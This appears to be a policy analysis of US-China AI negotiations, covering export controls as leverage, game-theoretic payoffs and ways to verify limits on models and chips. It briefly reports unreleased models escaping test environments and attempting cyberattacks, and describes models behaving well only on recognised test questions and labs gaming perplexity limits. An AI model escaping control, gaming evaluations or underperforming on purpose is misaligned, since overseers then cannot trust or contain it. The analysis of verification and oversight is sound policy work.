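MacCarthy and Schonander object to any bargain. They want experts from both countries to share how they test models and reduce risks, and each government to decide for itself how to use the information. They call this "parallel" action, a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Neither side would adopt a safety measure only because the other does, or in return for a concession. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for which the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce what each already wanted.

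They reject offering China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They would also stop Washington from using the talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire, who wants much tighter export controls, agrees that the dialogue should not cover export controls. Singer's proposal is similar. He would have the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave before its release, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialised biological knowledge.

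One argument for separating the two subjects is that linking them gives both governments a reason to delay useful steps. If Washington offers chips in exchange for restraint, a government that has already restricted its models has nothing left to trade. Take the earlier case in which China gains 1 by restricting its models without a deal and 6 with one. If Beijing acts now, it gets 1. If it holds out, it gets 6 with probability r and otherwise, for the time being, nothing. Holding out is therefore better whenever r, the chance of a deal, is above about 17 percent. A vague hope of chips could delay a measure that Beijing wanted to take anyway. American officials would be similarly tempted to withhold useful test results, or to impose a new control in order to trade it away.

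In 2025, Washington eased its own security rules in exchange for money, under the revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD that Bauerle Danzman describes. After that, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that it would trade away other controls too. There is no comparable evidence that Beijing has delayed a safety measure to get something in return for it. The commercial benefits of open models are enough to explain its lenient treatment of open-source releases, though that treatment would also be consistent with such a tactic.

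The other danger is that a trade dispute could stop the technical work. Xinhua reported in September that the AI dialogue takes place during trade consultations between the same officials, which makes this hard to avoid. Mistrust is already a problem for the modest incident channel, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If that channel also depended on chip shipments, a tariff dispute might close it just when one government needed to report an accident.

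Supporters of linkage can reply that China brings up the export controls even when they aren't on the agenda, as it did in Geneva. Mallaby asks Americans to imagine being subject to rules that deny a country chips, the machines to make them and even advice from Americans on how to use them. He calls the controls an act of aggression and thinks they can't be good for the dialogue. But American officials can listen to a complaint without offering anything in return. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in the same week that Washington tightened the rules, so China can object to the controls without making their easing a condition for talks.

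A more serious drawback of MacCarthy and Schonander's advice is that it gives up on the promise Mallaby most wants. They think pressing China to restrict open-source models would be a mistake, because Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI. They add that the United States places no such restrictions on its own developers, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". They would let the two sides discuss how to make open models more secure but not, for now, whether to publish them.

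That is good advice for exchanging test methods or reporting accidents, where each side gains from taking part. It helps little with an open-weight model that Beijing sees as a commercial asset and Washington sees as a weapon. The two governments could discuss chips and open weights in a separate channel, which would protect the technical talks from trade disputes. But Beijing would still have an incentive to hold out, because it would expect something in return for restraint, whichever officials negotiated it.

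### Would looser controls restore trust?

DigiconAsia's *China scoffs at America’s surprise offer to offloading downgraded AI tech* (2025) reports that when Washington eased its rules in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials and media warned companies about relying on American chips and called them a potential cybersecurity threat. Mallaby describes the controls as aggression, which suggests that removing some of them would improve relations, but these first attempts did not go well.

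The H200 decision that December had a similar reception. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, said that "China’s leaders can’t believe their luck". But Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had got little in return for something China did not want.

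After four years of controls and Washington's reversals over the H20, Beijing has good reasons to be unmoved by an offer of chips. If the damage to trust is already done, loosening the controls gives up leverage without repairing that damage.

Still, relations between the two countries have recovered from much worse. Their armies fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and in 2000 Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations. That recovery took half a century and many steps, and a change in export licensing could be at most one such step. The loosening of 2025 was also a poor test, because Washington offered weaker or older chips, took a share of the revenue and signed no agreement that would have made the change last. Offering chips under a formal safety agreement might persuade Beijing that Washington was serious about the agreement, but it would be unlikely to persuade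 Beijing to stop building its own chips.

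## Would threatening tighter controls work better than offering looser ones?

Washington could also seek an agreement by making China worse off without one. Goldstein and Salib would threaten China with tighter controls and drop the threat if Beijing accepted a limit on both countries' AI. McGuire would tighten the controls first and expects a serious agreement only once China has fallen much further behind.

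### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Shortly before Goldstein and Salib published their proposal in October 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. The proposal is about how to get China to slow down as well.

Goldstein and Salib think a threat is necessary because Beijing will not accept permanent second place. The logic runs roughly as follows:

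1. Beijing compares any deal with what it expects to happen without one.
2. While it expects to catch up, a deal that freezes the present order looks worse than carrying on.
3. The United States can change that expectation by threatening to slow Chinese AI sharply.
4. Beijing then prefers a limit on both countries to a race in which only China is held back.

Chip controls are the obvious way to carry out such a threat. Washington could stop licensing H200s, cut off China's access to rented compute or restrict more chipmaking equipment. If China agreed to a pacing deal, it would avoid these measures and also get a limit on American labs, which it could not get from chip shipments.

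Goldstein and Salib had previously favoured a gentler approach. Their paper *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) proposed a joint AI lab that the two governments would control equally, and contrasted it with restricting China's chips. It also used an analogy to explain when a country should want to call off a race. The winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the rival has ten miles to go, may as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel.

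Pressure that makes China willing to accept a pacing deal could make the United States unwilling to accept one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country, losing it is worth −4 and calling it off is worth 0. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it would rather stop. If tighter controls on China raise that chance to 90 percent, racing is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it would rather continue.

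The result changes if the race is dangerous whoever wins, for instance because hurried labs lose control of their models. Suppose this danger lowers each country's payoff by another 1, and Beijing thinks it has an even chance of winning now but a 10 percent chance if Washington tightens the controls.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race without new controls | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Race with China throttled | −0.5 | −4.5 |
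| Equal limits on both | 0 | 0 |

Washington would carry out the threat if China refused a deal, because a payoff of −0.5 is better than −1.5, but it would not throttle China if China agreed, because 0 is better than −0.5. Beijing can therefore believe both the threat and the promise. Without the shared danger, Beijing could believe only the threat, since Washington would gain 0.5 by throttling China whether or not Beijing agreed.

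In this example, China would accept equal limits without a threat. A threat becomes necessary when the deal leaves the United States ahead. A limit that both countries adopted today would do that, at least at first. If China valued second place at −3, it would refuse such a deal now and accept it only to avoid tighter controls. The deal might then last only as long as the threat did.

### McGuire's plan

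McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude to AI safety. Washington could loosen the controls and hope Beijing responds in good faith, tighten them, or wait for an AI disaster comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He considers tightening the only responsible choice.

He would close four routes to American technology: buying chips under licence, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them, and manufacturing them with American tools. The November 2026 rule deals mainly with renting and smuggling. It doesn't end sales of the H200 or stop Chinese factories from using American equipment they already own, so Washington has adopted only part of his plan.

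McGuire expects a wide and growing gap to make Beijing see American AI as a profound threat. Beijing would then welcome even modest limits on American capabilities, and because it would have little leverage, it would have to give more than it got. It would also be more likely to comply, since better American models would help Washington catch and punish violations. In the meantime, he would hold a dialogue confined to safety, mainly to build relationships for later negotiations.

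The plan depends on whether tighter controls can extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Its alternative is a "transactional" policy, under which Chinese companies would rent compute from the big American cloud providers.

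If an American lab's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and Chinese labs have equally good methods, as in the earlier illustration of the compute race, each ratio implies a lag of roughly log(ratio) / log 12 years.

| | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times, 9 months | 12 times, 12 months |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times, 8 months | 17 times, 14 months |
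| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times, 5 months | 5 times, 8 months |

No policy in the table produces a lag of 18 months, which would require a compute advantage of about 42-fold, or 24 months, which would require 144-fold. The same advantage gives a longer lag if effective compute grows more slowly. If it grew only sixfold a year, a 17-fold advantage would mean a lag of 19 months. But the sixfold advantage that Rhodium Group expects without strict enforcement would then mean a lag of a full year, which is longer than any that testers measured in 2026. McGuire's range looks optimistic on compute alone, though it is still possible if American labs keep their best methods secret or use their extra compute to automate research.

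### Do complaints show that pressure works?

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, offers some evidence from China. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for Townhall during the Beijing summit of May 2026, he describes meetings with Communist Party advisers, heads of AI labs and security strategists. They complained first about export controls, then limits on remote access to compute, then the blacklisting of companies. After that, they asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that Trump's approach is working, and that the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing because Washington had no leverage.

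Chinese officials' complaints about the controls are good evidence that the controls hurt, but weak evidence that they make Beijing more willing to compromise, because a government that would never give way would complain too. Suppose officials would complain 95 percent of the time if pressure worked and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. Hearing a complaint should then multiply the odds that pressure works by only about 1.06.

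Beall calls the request to manage risk new, which would make it more significant, but McGuire writes that the Chinese government has long sought an AI safety dialogue. Beall's counterparts may also have chosen their words for a visitor with contacts in Washington. When he praised Cold War nuclear coordination, one of them replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union", which suggests little enthusiasm for limits.

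The timing doesn't much support Beall's argument either. Washington had already restricted China's access to chips for 19 months when the Geneva talks took place, so it had leverage then. By May 2026 it had made H200 licences easier to get, although it had added other measures, such as a White House directive against distillation. The new interest in talks could just as well have come from Mythos, which Beall himself says made the dangers real.

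Beall proposes a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls, not trade them for anything. Below the floor, the two countries would coordinate on the risks of AI being used as a weapon or escaping human control. He asked for a sentence in a joint statement acknowledging these risks and an official on each side to handle them. Modest steps like these could succeed because both governments want them, whether or not the controls add any pressure.

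### Would a country far ahead accept limits?

The footrace suggests that American interest in a deal would shrink as the lead grew. McGuire doesn't explain why a dominant United States would limit itself, but his plan may need only small concessions. If the agreement were meant to keep dangerous models from terrorists, the United States could accept common rules for testing and releasing models and still keep its lead. The objection is much stronger against a pacing deal, which would stop American labs from using their advantage.

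Rhodium Group describes an argument for tighter controls from Anthropic and others. They believe that AI capable of building its own successors is close, and dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of development, but that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. In their view, tighter controls make American restraint possible by slowing China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, writes that people who fear that slowing down would let China win misread its capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could safely slow down without first slowing China.

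A large lead would give American labs some time, but they would use it up by slowing down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical paper on American and Chinese restraint, finds that a leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research gets overtaken unless it finishes first. Both countries benefit if both hold back, but they may keep racing because neither wants to stop alone. A threat might help by giving China a reason to agree to stop at the same time as the United States.

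Pressure could also lead to war. Goldstein and Salib warned in their 2025 article that if one country expects the other to leap ahead, that expectation alone might lead it to fight early, because it thinks it would lose a later war. A plan to double or triple the American lead and a threat to slow China's AI development both give Beijing a reason to think this way. A threat that Beijing can end by signing a fair agreement is less dangerous than pressure with no stated end.

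### Pressure and self-reliance

Tighter controls may also push China to stop needing American technology. Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort, because they deepen the dependence that its government and companies are trying to escape. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for China, and describes how Chinese developers responded with better software and models that need less compute.

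Rhodium Group estimates that under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only fivefold if it grows quickly. The transactional policy would also give a fivefold advantage if production grows slowly. So if tighter controls caused Chinese factories to succeed, Washington would have given up chip sales and ended with the same advantage it could have had under the transactional policy.

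But this objection needs evidence that new pressure would add much to China's already enormous effort to become self-reliant. In an earlier analysis, Rhodium Group wrote that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" that effort. The loosening of 2025 did not reverse it. According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of the chips Washington had just approved and to exclude them from domestic subsidies. If Beijing pursues self-reliance under both tighter and looser controls, a new threat may provoke little extra effort. The supply of machines and engineers also limits how fast chip factories can grow, and tighter equipment controls would slow that growth further.

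Any strategy that uses the controls as leverage has to work before China can rely on its own chips. A threat that frightens Beijing in 2027 may not in 2030, and McGuire's plan schedules the serious negotiations late.

### Will Beijing believe Washington?

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work. Norris's conditions are that the target needs the goods more than the other side needs to sell them, that it has no good substitute, and that the demand is small enough for the target to accept.

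Threats over advanced chips work somewhat better, because American labs would buy any chips that China didn't and the November rule makes substitutes harder to find. Whether the demand is small enough for Beijing to accept depends on the deal. Beijing could keep a few dangerous models closed without giving up its ambitions, but accepting permanent second place would mean giving them up, as Goldstein and Salib recognise.

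China can also retaliate, most obviously by restricting rare earth exports, and the fear of disrupting trade has held Washington back before. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held off on new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington would tighten controls because a company had published a model when it had not done so in response to spying.

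The rule on remote access is the best evidence against that doubt. Tang notes that Washington issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi. American exposure may also be falling. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026), Trump predicted, following deals with Australia, India and Japan, that within ten months America would have all the rare earths it needs. That is a politician's forecast, but if it is roughly right, a threat would be safer for Washington in late 2027 than now.

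Washington's own reversals may harm its credibility more than fear of retaliation does. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire called the administration's policy on chips "incoherent", and the reversals have continued. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed and delayed blacklisting the company for months, then blacklisted it on 23 November after the scandal broke. In the same week as the new rule, a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations reported a House committee's finding that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. The approved chips may not have been delivered, and Bessent was still describing few orders, but approving sales on this scale while closing loopholes makes Washington's intentions hard to judge.

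The White House and Congress also want different things. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, argues that the White House believes the United States can only shape China's technological rise, while Congress still thinks it can stop that rise by withholding technology. In CEPA's view, this split weakens the credibility of the whole strategy. Beijing might think that the president would lift any restriction for a good trade deal, which would weaken American threats. It might also think that Congress would stop him from lifting a restriction even after China had complied, which would weaken American promises.

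McGuire answers that loopholes and weak enforcement are policy choices, which a government can change. That is true, but a new policy takes time to become credible. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between dealmaking and strict enforcement, partly because Washington fears retaliation.

### What happens while the controls take effect?

Tighter controls would take years to work, so they would do little about a model that could appear within months. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. In the earlier illustration, even a perfect embargo would take about a year and a half to produce an 18-month lag. McGuire himself said on the podcast that a decision to stop exporting chips would take a few years to have an effect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases,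 adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained.

A threat tied to releases could influence that decision, but maximum pressure could not, since the controls would tighten either way.

McGuire replies that the alternatives are worse, because loosening the controls would mean betting on China's goodwill, and waiting would mean betting on a disaster large enough to change Beijing's mind but not so large that it ruins everyone. The safety dialogue he proposes could also produce some narrow agreements sooner, on dangers both countries want to prevent. But he expects no effective agreement while China believes it can catch up, so his plan would leave a period in which Chinese labs can publish what they like.

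Delay is a drawback of both approaches, because negotiations over an offer of chips could drag on for as long as a pressure campaign. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, suggests that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

### Offer, threat or both

Mallaby wants China to promise to keep its dangerous models closed. Under the combined approach, Washington would enforce the existing rules against smuggling and unlicensed renting, offer China licensed rented compute if it kept that promise, and withdraw a stated amount of that compute after each dangerous release.

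| | Offer of chips | Threat of tighter controls | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| If China complies | It gains compute | It avoids a loss | It gains some compute |
| If China refuses | Nothing changes | Washington must act or lose credibility | Washington withholds compute and tightens |
| If China cheats | It keeps the chips | Washington can still tighten | It loses the rented compute |
| As Chinese chips improve | The offer is worth less | The threat hurts less | Both weaken |
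| Risk of retaliation | Low | High | Moderate |
| What Beijing must believe | The chips will keep coming | Washington will tighten, but only if China refuses | All of these |

Maximum pressure fits none of these columns because China can't end it by complying. But it could strengthen a later offer or threat. Rhodium Group thinks any coherent policy, including a transactional one, must close the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting, since nobody will make concessions for compute they can already get.

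The advantage of combining the two can be estimated with the earlier numbers, in which restricting its models costs China 2 and tighter controls would cost it 3. Let t be the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that Washington would carry out its threat, and s the probability that it would deliver a promised reward. China complies if the reward, r, is large enough that

s × r − 2 ≥ −3t, or r ≥ (2 − 3t) / s

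If the United States makes no threat, it must offer Beijing a fully credible reward worth 2. A threat that Beijing thinks has a 50 percent chance of being real is not enough by itself, because the expected loss of 1.5 is less than 2. But adding that threat to the offer cuts the necessary reward from 2 to 0.5. Each unit of reward reduces the US gain by 0.8, so the gain rises from 4.4 to 5.6.

If Washington's reversals reduce t to 20 percent and s to 50 percent, the reward must be worth 2.8 and the American gain falls to about 3.8. That is still more than the 2.8 the United States would gain from an offer alone with the same doubts about delivery. Combining a threat with an offer therefore requires less trust in either one, but it is harder to run, and Beijing must also believe that complying will spare it the penalty.

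For non-proliferation, this makes a combination the most promising of the three options, provided the reward is rented compute and the penalties are modest enough for Washington to impose. A pacing deal has to rely more on the threat, because extra compute is a dangerous reward. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if compute keeps growing while both countries pause, a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

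## Could the terms be checked, and the chips withheld if they were broken?

Cutting China's access to compute after each dangerous release works only if Washington can tell that the release broke the agreement and still has compute to withhold. Repeated exchange has the same weakness, because a side that cheats unnoticed will still get what it was promised in the next exchange. Beijing would need similar assurance about American labs, since the same rules would bind them.

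Inspections can also endanger the side being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. If no inspection can do both, two rivals may keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative see the same difficulty in AI. A government could show a rival its road-traffic statistics without much worry, but not its state secrets, and AI labs hold a lot of information they want to keep secret.

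China could make at least four kinds of promise. They appear below from the easiest to check to the hardest.

### No dangerous open-weight releases

An inspector could check this promise without going to China. She would download the model like any other user, remove its safeguards, give it some extra training and test whether it helps with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The test would reveal none of the lab's secrets, because the lab has already published the weights. But to prove that a model had crossed the line on biological weapons, American officials might have to show Beijing their questions and the correct answers, which amount to partial instructions for making them.

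A Chinese company could hardly hide a release, since it wants users, but it could hide its part in one. The weights might be posted from an anonymous account, and Beijing could say they were stolen. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest addressing doubts about who is to blame by requiring governments to report violations. A government can be expected to notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its failure to report one would count against it.

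This check detects a breach only after the weights are public, which is too late to prevent the harm, though it can still justify a punishment.

### Government review before release

Mallaby bases this review on the work of a drug regulator, which can buy a pill from a pharmacy and compare it with the one it approved. Inspectors could do the same with an open-weight model by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file they tested and comparing it with the published file's fingerprint. If anyone had changed even one parameter, the fingerprints would differ.

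A closed model is harder to check, because an outsider can't see which version is answering. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers' questions and make the model behave well when answering them. Outside tests would also miss a model that a company uses only internally.

Under Mallaby's plan, Chinese officials would review Chinese models. American officials would want to know whether the Chinese reviewers had tested a model properly, and the surest way to find out is to repeat the tests before the release. That would require having the lab's unpublished weights and the American test questions in the same place.

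A technique called Confidential Computing might let both sides keep their secrets during testing. The lab encrypts its weights and the testers encrypt their questions, so that only a program both sides have read and agreed to, running on particular hardware, can decrypt them. The hardware runs the program without showing either side the other's data, and signs a result that can be as short as "pass" or "fail". According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But they think skilled attackers could probably break the existing versions, and here the attackers would be intelligence agencies. Choosing who makes the hardware would also be hard, because Beijing would suspect an American chip of leaking the weights and Washington would suspect a Huawei chip of leaking the questions.

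### Security for model weights

Keeping a model closed achieves little if thieves can copy it. An inspector would check who has access to the weights, read the logs of who has copied them, and perhaps hire hackers to try to steal them. A careless lab could tighten its security before the visit. It could also keep a second, badly protected copy elsewhere, since a model with a trillion parameters fits on one large hard drive.

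The inspector's report would list the lab's weak points, which a foreign spy would want to know. Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe here, and neither government seems at all likely to let the other carry out such an inspection.

Whistleblowers are a more promising source of evidence. Baker and colleagues do not think their methods necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, but they note that employees know whether security rules affect their daily work. Each government could also audit its own labs and tell the other that it had done so. This would prove little, but it may be enough for a promise that both governments have their own reasons to keep.

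### Limits on training

A pacing deal would have to limit what labs do inside their data centres. Baker and colleagues break the task of checking this into four parts. The inspectors have to establish that

1. the lab trained and ran its models in the way it declared;
2. those models comply with the rules;
3. the known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
4. there are no large hidden data centres or collections of chips.

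A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If the four checks have 90, 80, 70 and 20 percent chances of catching a violation, the deal as a whole has about a 20 percent chance of catching one.

The remedy is to have several independent ways of making each check. Baker and colleagues find six: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Suppose, for illustration, that each would catch a violation 30 percent of the time. If the six were truly independent, the chance that at least one would catch it is

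1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

Only three of the six verification methods, the ones that rely on people, could start soon. The other three need years of engineering, and until then a determined government could probably evade them. With three methods, the chance of detecting a violation falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Even that estimate is too high if a state that silences whistleblowers also coaches the people its rival interviews, because the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently.

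*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as feasible now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who counts the chips still doesn't know what they will compute after she leaves. To find out, she would need the lab's weights, data and training code, or at least a trusted machine that could read them for her.

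Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when used on a small scale, and their methods would miss a small group running a model that somebody else trained. Limits on training are therefore a poor way to stop terrorists from using weights that are already public.

Frontier training runs may also be getting too small to detect. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. An H200 can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 8,000 chip-years, or 32,000 H200s running for three months. A training run a tenth of that size would need about 3,200, close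 to the lower end of what Baker and colleagues hope to monitor. They don't expect any fixed limit to work forever, but they think verification gives time to prepare defences before an ability spreads.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

An agreement could limit how capable models become instead of limiting compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

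Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It restates pretraining loss in a more intuitive form. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability, p, to each next word, or piece of a word, that actually appears. Then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a perplexity that labs agree not to go below.

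The proposal is attractive because inspectors would have to check only one number, measured on the same text for every lab. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They address AI labs in general and offer no plan for a treaty with China.

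Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to his figures, as reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

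Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit applied only to pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

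*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to cheat on a perplexity limit. A lab could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the lab's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The test text would also have to stay secret, because labs would want bad scores under a limit, and a lab that had seen the text could teach its model to predict only that text poorly.

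These problems are manageable if American labs choose an auditor they all trust. They are much more serious between the United States and China, because the auditor would be reading the secrets that make one country's models better than the other's. Even the score reveals some information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

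Kaplan would add other measures, including general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would give a truer picture but require more access. Anthropic gave METR internal data to estimate the speedup but kept much of the evidence from competitors, and a Chinese inspector would be working for a competitor.

Under a capability limit, better methods would also accumulate unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the limit could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without it. They still support the proposal because even a temporary slowdown provides time and others can amend a flawed standard. That is reasonable for an agreement among companies under one government, but between rival states, a violation discovered late might decide the race.

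### How fast could Washington withdraw the chips?

China can easily check whether the United States is keeping its promise to allow chip exports, since it can see whether the chips arrive. The United States' main concern is how much it could take back if China broke the agreement.

| Form of access | How Washington would stop it | Time needed | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the controls | Issue a new rule, or pass a law if Congress made the repeal | Weeks to years | All delivered chips |
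| Renewable licences | Refuse, suspend or revoke them | Days | All delivered chips |
| Rented compute | Order the provider to close the account | Hours to days | Models it has already trained and copied |
| Chips that report their location | Nothing to stop, unless the chip has a lock | – | The chips |

Even after a repeal, the Commerce Department could restore a control almost overnight, as the November rule on remote access showed. Renewable licences are still better for bargaining, because the chip supply ends when they expire unless officials renew them. Restoring a repealed control would require an official to start a fight with Beijing and Nvidia.

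Neither method affects a chip that has already arrived in China. A Chinese company owns it and keeps it where no American official can seize it. The chip doesn't need to contact Nvidia to run, and its owner can refuse any software update that might disable it. Nvidia could stop providing repairs and new software, but the chip would lose its value only slowly.

Rented compute stays under the provider's control and can be cut off. Suppose Washington supplies compute equal to another 10,000 H200s every month. China breaks the agreement after a year, and Washington needs three months to notice and respond, by which time the total has reached the equivalent of 150,000 H200s. In those three months China gets about 35,000 chip-years of computing, whether it bought or rented the chips. After that, it gets nothing more from rented chips, but a further 600,000 chip-years from purchased chips if they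 last another four years.

Renting has weaknesses too. Once a Chinese lab has trained a model on rented chips and copied it to China, nobody can take it back. A local company in Malaysia may also obey Washington more slowly than Microsoft or Amazon would. And renting exposes Chinese secrets, since the lab's weights and data would be on a foreign company's machines. Confidential computing can hide them from the provider, but the provider could then count only the hours of chip use, and couldn't tell whether its customer was training a harmless model or a dangerous one.

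Chips that report their location help against smuggling. Chatham House describes the Chip Security Act as requiring companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways of doing so, from visits and video tours to a new, non-intrusive method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a message from a server in Singapore goes there and back within five thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

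Location checks would show that a rented chip was still in Malaysia, but not what it was computing. They would reveal even less of what Washington wants to know about chips sold openly to China. Engineers could add a lock that stops a chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Baker and colleagues urge caution with mechanisms that can enforce terms as well as verify them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve their use. Chinese officials are already wary of American chips and would be unlikely to build their AI industry on ones that Washington could switch off, so a lock would remove much of the offer's value. The paper on near-term methods makes a better case for location checks as practice, because governments could use chip exports to test techniques that a broader AI agreement would later need.

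### What can a president promise?

The president can loosen the chip controls alone, since Congress has given the executive broad authority over exports. But without a treaty, which needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, the next president can reverse the concession. Trump did this to President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, leaving it in 2018, three years after it was made. Trump's own term ends in January 2029, so Beijing could count on a promise of licences for about two years at most.

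Promises about American labs are even harder to keep. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would probably need a new law, which would have to survive a free-speech challenge. The president could therefore find it easier to allow chip exports to China than to hold American labs to the same limits as Chinese ones.

Congress may soon restrict which chips can be sold to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, which was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar for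 at least 18 months sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Sales of the H200 could continue case by case.

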